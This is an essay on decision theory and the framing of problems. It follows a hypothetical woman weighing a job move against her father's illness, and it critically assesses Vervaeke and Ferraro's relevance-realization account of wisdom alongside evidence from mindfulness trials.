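Suppose a firm in a city four hours away offers Ruth a job. She starts with the money. If she stays, she will have £20,000 a year left after tax and rent. If she moves, she will have £26,000 if the new firm keeps its largest client and £12,000 if it doesn't. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it will keep the client.

| | Firm keeps the client (70%) | Firm loses the client (30%) | Average |
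|---|---|---|---|
| Move | £26,000 | £12,000 | £21,800 |
| Stay | £20,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 |

Moving leaves her £1,800 a year better off on average, so she decides to accept. While working out a moving date, she thinks of her Sunday visits to her father and remembers that last time he had to sit down halfway up the stairs. She rings him and learns that he is seriously ill.

Ruth could treat this as one more cost. If living far from her father is as bad as losing £3,000 a year, the value of moving falls to £18,800 and she should stay. But the illness also makes other options worth considering, such as asking the firm to let her work from home four days a week, or starting in the summer. Other states of the world now matter too, including how fast the illness progresses and whether her father wants her help. Her goal is no longer simply to have more money, and she may not yet know what would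 count as a good result.

Suppose working from home turns out to be the best option. Like the bus in the umbrella example, it was missing from the original table, so Ruth could not have found it by adding a penalty.

Decision theorists know that such tables leave things out. Thoma fills one in for a plan to live on a boat for a year, then calls it "hopelessly underspecified" because it omits whether there will be enough money. In 1999 James M. Joyce proposed the rule that the description of an outcome must include any circumstance that would make the agent like the outcome more or less. By this rule Ruth's table was incomplete from the start, since she would always have preferred £26,000 and a healthy father to £26,000 and a sick one.

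A table that followed the rule completely would describe what Savage called a grand world, and nobody could finish it. Joyce therefore lets people use a smaller table to the extent that they are justified in believing it would give the same answer as the full one. This test seems sensible, since Ruth would have had some justification for leaving her father out if he had been in good health on her last visit, and had much less after seeing him on the stairs. But she had to connect the stairs with the job offer before the test could help her. In a passage Riedl quotes, Savage was "unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds" and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience.

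Drawing up the table also involves judging which differences are worth caring about. Suppose Ruth prefers Leeds to York, York to staying, and staying to Leeds. Decision theorists count such circular preferences as irrational. Ruth could deny that hers are circular by saying that staying when she could have gone to Leeds is a different outcome from staying when she could have gone to York. But if people may draw any distinction they like, they can explain away any inconsistency in this way.

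Thoma reports a rule that John Broome proposed to prevent this. Two outcomes count as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. To apply the rule, Ruth needs to know which differences could justify a preference, and she couldn't learn that from an account of what she happens to find relevant.

### Framing while deliberating

Jaeger and colleagues argue that an organism has to frame a problem before it can use rules of inference to solve it. This is plainly true in one sense, since Ruth couldn't compare salaries until she regarded salary as relevant. But she was still framing the problem while she deliberated. She thought of her father because she was planning the move, so her reasoning within the first frame led her to the second. Jaeger and colleagues can accept this, because they also describe relevance realization as a process that never finishes.

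Some reframing is a form of deliberation. When Ruth asks whether caring for her father is her job or one she should share with her brother, she is weighing reasons to decide what the problem is. Relevance realization therefore can't just supply the material for a separate process of deliberation, because deliberation produces some of that material.

A new frame can also be worse than the old one. If Ruth badly wants to leave, she may start to see the illness as a question of her father's independence, and moving away as a way of respecting it.

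Ruth can prepare to some extent for facts she hasn't thought of. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) describe a puzzle about what they call limited awareness. Agents can't control which possibilities they are unaware of, and are surprised when they discover one. Yet they seem to learn in which situations they are likely to be missing something. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of choosing between careers, where people often leave out something important.

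*Unintended Consequences* (2026) includes a formal model of an agent who knows that her picture of what causes what may be incomplete. She can't assign a probability to a specific possibility that has never occurred to her, but she can allow that such a possibility may exist. The paper contrasts her with an agent who is certain that the truth is among the possibilities she is now considering, no matter how often surprises have forced her to abandon earlier beliefs.

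Suppose Ruth knows that she left out something important in three of her last ten big decisions. Waiting a week costs her £200 and gives her an even chance of discovering any such omission, which would save her £4,000 on average. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × 0.5 × £4,000, or £600, which is £400 more than it costs. She can work this out without knowing what she might have left out, though she must assume that this decision is like her earlier ones.

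### Consistency and fit

In *Rationality and Relevance Realization*, Riedl and Vervaeke (2022) try to bring together two schools of thought about rationality. The axiomatic school asks whether people's choices are consistent in the way decision theory requires. The ecological school asks how well a method of choosing works in a particular environment, and often finds that a simple rule of thumb does better than an elaborate calculation.

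The two schools disagree about a 1981 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The first programme would certainly save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second programme.

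These choices are inconsistent on the axiomatic view, because only the wording changed. Riedl replies that a director in a real meeting could learn something from the wording. A colleague who talks about lives saved may be passing on useful experience, or trying to sell a programme. Whether the director should ignore the wording depends on who is speaking and why.

Riedl and Vervaeke describe two conflicts that an agent has to manage, one between speed and accuracy and another similar to that between efficiency and resilience. They argue that nobody can work out the best compromise in advance, so the agent has to keep reassessing what kind of situation it is in. On this view, the axioms of decision theory are a cultural tool, like long division, that people can use once they have turned a large world into a small one.

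This is a reasonable division of labour, but people can accept much of it without accepting the theory of relevance realization. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, points out that Savage had already limited the axioms to small worlds. *Axiomatic and ecological rationality* argues that each school is flexible enough to accept important insights from the other.

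The axioms can also help before the framing is finished. Suppose Ruth favours the job when she thinks of the £6,000 she might gain, and rejects it when she thinks of the £8,000 she might lose. Her inconsistency gives her a reason to look again at how she set up the problem.

### Foolishness and its remedies

Riedl and Vervaeke want to judge rationality by how well an organism and its environment continue to fit each other. Vervaeke and Ferraro had earlier proposed a more ambitious standard, that wisdom has to contribute to a good life. They describe three ways in which something can be relevant to such a life.

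Facts can be relevant to each other, as Ruth's father's illness and the length of the train journey are, or to a person's goals, as the salary is to Ruth's. A person can also be relevant to others. A visit from Ruth, for example, may matter more to her father than anything she could buy him. Vervaeke and Ferraro call this kind of relevance transcendence, and think that wise people are especially concerned with it.

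On their view, a knowledgeable person can still be foolish. For example, someone with a good theory of marriage can give another couple useful advice but may be unable to repair their own marriage, because doing so means changing how they see their partner and themselves.

Vervaeke and Ferraro explain why such failures last using Perkins's idea of self-reinforcing patterns, with depression as their example. Someone who expects to fail pays attention to setbacks, which bring earlier setbacks to mind and make the next failure seem more likely. The person may then stop trying things that could have gone well.

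More information might not help if a person notices it selectively. Suppose someone has as many successes as failures, but notices 80% of the failures and only 20% of the successes. After ten of each, they have noticed 8 failures and 2 successes. After a hundred of each, they have noticed 80 failures and 20 successes. The proportion is just as misleading as before, but it now seems to rest on much better evidence.

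But information about the filter could help. Someone who knew both percentages could divide the 80 failures by 0.8 and the 20 successes by 0.2, and find that there were 100 of each. Ordinary facts can also correct a bad frame, as the news of the illness did for Ruth. Vervaeke and Ferraro go too far when they call factual knowledge largely powerless against misframing, though their claim may be true of people caught in a loop like this one.

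They recommend active open-mindedness to correct errors of inference and mindfulness to correct errors of framing. Active open-mindedness, a term from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, means looking for biases in one's own reasoning and correcting them, for example by searching for evidence against a conclusion one likes. Mindfulness means noticing how one is paying attention and learning to shift it. A wise person also coordinates the two, which people can learn to do by imagining how someone wiser would see their situation.

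Vervaeke and Ferraro liken open-mindedness to Aristotle's *sophia*, the understanding of first principles, because it relies on rules of inference that hold everywhere. They liken mindfulness to *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, because it helps people deal with particular events as they unfold. The second comparison leaves out Aristotle's distinction between practical wisdom and cleverness, the ability to find the means to any goal, good or bad. A burglar could become very good at noticing and redirecting attention. Vervaeke and Ferraro agree that wisdom is inherently virtuous, but its virtue has to come from something other than mindfulness.

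### What the trials found

Good evidence shows that mindfulness training helps some people. In 2016 Willem Kuyken and colleagues combined data from nine trials with 1,258 patients who had recovered from repeated depression. Within 60 weeks, 38% of those who took a course of mindfulness-based cognitive therapy relapsed, compared with 49% of those who did not. This fits the idea that mindfulness can break a self-reinforcing pattern. But the therapy also includes cognitive exercises and contact with a group, so the trials don't establish that a change in attention was responsible for the lower relapse rate.

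Eric Garland and colleagues (2022) gave 250 adults who had chronic pain and were misusing opioids either a mindfulness-based programme or supportive group therapy. Nine months after treatment, 45% of the mindfulness group were no longer misusing opioids, compared with 24% of the therapy group. The programme also trained people to reinterpret difficult events and savour pleasant ones, so again mindfulness may explain only part of the difference.

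A more direct test of framing would use problems that people get stuck on because they see them in the wrong way. In 2012 Brian Ostafin and Kyle Kassman found that a short mindfulness exercise helped people solve insight problems, but not problems that needed only step-by-step analysis. Vervaeke and Ferraro would predict this pattern, though the study was small and used puzzles. In 2023 Nur Hani Zainal and Michelle Newman reviewed 111 randomised trials of mindfulness and found small to moderate improvements in several mental abilities, including how accurately people switch between tasks. But switching tasks on an experimenter's signal is much easier than realising, unprompted, that one has been asking the wrong question.

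The benefits also don't extend to everyone. In 2022 Kuyken and colleagues reported a trial with more than 8,000 pupils at 85 British schools. Mindfulness lessons did no more than the schools' usual teaching to reduce the risk of depression or improve well-being. Many pupils hardly practised outside class, so the trial is better evidence about offering mindfulness to a whole school than about the effects of regular practice.

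None of these trials measured whether people became wiser. Vervaeke and Ferraro list tests that would come closer. They predict that wise people will score highly on both mindfulness and open-mindedness, and that they won't have to struggle against temptation because tempting things will stand out to them less. Researchers could check this second prediction by tracking where people look and how their heart rate varies while they wait for a reward. In *Cultivating Wisdom through the Theory of Relevance Realization*, Gubáš proposes a daily exercise of comparing what stands out now with what would stand out to a wiser person. The proposal is based on an analysis of three papers and has no supporting data.

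### When what stands out is not a reason

A person's attention can be well organised around the wrong thing. Someone addicted to heroin may spot a dealer across a crowded street, remember who still owes them money, and ignore everything that won't help them get the next dose. This fits Vervaeke and Ferraro's description of relevance realization. A comfortable person may live for years next to someone who can't afford heating and never notice. The comfortable person isn't stuck on a problem and feels no need for a new frame.

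Most of us would say that the addict gives the drug too much importance and that the comfortable person misses a reason to help. The theory's supporters need a standard of correctness to say this, and their work suggests more than one.

Jaeger and colleagues offer survival as a minimum standard, by which the right action is the one that keeps the organism alive. Riedl uses this standard to defend people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, because harm can threaten an organism's existence. This defense makes sense when a loss could be fatal, but people show the same tendency with small sums of money.

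The survival standard counts against a heroin habit that is likely to kill, but not against an addiction someone can live with for 50 years. Nor does it count against ignoring the neighbour, whose cold house doesn't endanger the person next door. But it does count against a rescuer who runs into a burning building to save a stranger.

Supporters could reply that survival is only a minimum, and that people depend on each other, so fitting one's surroundings includes paying attention to others. That gives the comfortable person a reason to help neighbours who may one day return the favour, but not to help someone who is dying and will never be able to return it.

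A more familiar standard is the agent's own goals. Jaeger and colleagues define a rational action as the one that best serves the agent's current goal, given what the agent can do. By that definition, nothing is wrong with the addict's attention while the addict's goal is to get the drug.

A better version would use the goals that a person endorses. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished a willing addict, who is content to be addicted, from an unwilling one, who wants to be free of the craving. An unwilling addict's attention serves a desire that the addict rejects, so it is mistaken by the addict's own standard. Jaeger and colleagues appeal to Frankfurt's later work on what people care about, and Vervaeke and Ferraro say that a wise person identifies with some ways of developing but not others. But on this view a willing addict makes no mistake, and neither does a comfortable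 person who has never cared about the neighbours.

Decision theory has the same limitation. Thoma notes that expected utility theory only rules out certain combinations of preferences and doesn't prescribe anyone's ends. A supporter of relevance realization could accept the same limit and claim only to explain how people pursue whatever goals they have. That would be a defensible theory of attention, but not a theory of wisdom as Vervaeke and Ferraro understand it.

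The remaining possibility is that some facts are reasons whatever a person wants. On this view, the neighbour's cold house is a reason for the comfortable person to help, and someone who doesn't notice it misses something real. This view gives the most natural verdict on both original cases. Vervaeke and Ferraro seem to accept something like it. They follow the philosopher Susan Wolf in saying that a meaningful life involves a connection to something that has value whether or not one values it. They don't explain how to tell what has such value, and their theory of attention doesn't imply that anything does.

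Philosophers disagree about whether there are reasons of this kind. Bernard Williams argued in 1979 that a fact is a reason for someone only if sound deliberation could lead from that person's existing motives to acting on it. He counted imagination as part of deliberation. If picturing a winter without heating would move the comfortable person to help, Williams could agree that this person had a reason all along. The disagreement remains over people who would be unmoved however vividly they imagined it.

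Supporters could also reply that relevance depends on the relation between the agent and the world. The neighbour's need is a reason for the person next door, who can help, in a way that it isn't for a stranger abroad who can't. This is plausible, but the addict also has a close relation to the drug, so supporters still have to say which relations provide reasons.

Vervaeke and Ferraro's most modest reply would be that the theory explains how people come to notice reasons and leaves the question of what those reasons are to ethics. Vision scientists similarly explain how people see without having to explain why there are tables and chairs. But they rely on facts about the tables and chairs to tell an accurate perception from an illusion, and Vervaeke and Ferraro likewise need an independent view about what matters before they can call a frame foolish.

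### Advice for someone deciding

Telling someone who is stuck to reframe the problem does little good in itself, as Vervaeke and Ferraro acknowledge when they say that telling people to be insightful doesn't produce insight. It may help more to look for whatever has stayed the same across failed attempts, as Kaplan and Simon's work on the chessboard puzzle suggests. If Ruth has compared the two jobs five times and still can't choose, she might notice that every comparison assumed she had to accept the firm's terms or refuse them. This advice comes from research on how people search for solutions, and she can follow it without believing anything about opponent processing.

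Other people may see what she has missed. Vervaeke and Ferraro cite work by Paul Baltes and Ursula Staudinger in which people did better on tasks meant to measure wisdom after imagining a conversation with someone else. They also mention Staudinger's later view that imagining a familiar person isn't enough, and that people get more from a stranger trained to help them reflect on their lives.

Asking several people makes it more likely that someone will spot the missing fact. If each of three friends has a 40% chance of spotting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The chance will be lower if all three work at Ruth's office and think mainly about salaries, because they will tend to miss the same things, so she would do better to include her brother.

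Checking for neglected facts also makes sense without the theory. Ruth's calculation about waiting a week used only ordinary decision theory and her own record of past mistakes. She could spend the week asking who else the move would affect and what would make her regret it.

The theory adds most to practical advice when more facts and better arguments have already failed. If part of the problem is what stands out to a person, it makes sense to train attention as well as reasoning, and to do so before a crisis. Buddhists and Stoics recommended something similar long ago. Vervaeke and Ferraro explain why it might work, but the trials don't yet show that their explanation is right.

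All this advice is easier to follow for someone who already suspects a mistake. Ruth was uneasy because she remembered her father on the stairs. The comfortable person has no such memory, and may ask for advice only from people who are equally comfortable. Regular contact with the neighbour would probably help more than any method of deliberation, because it would make the cold house hard to miss.
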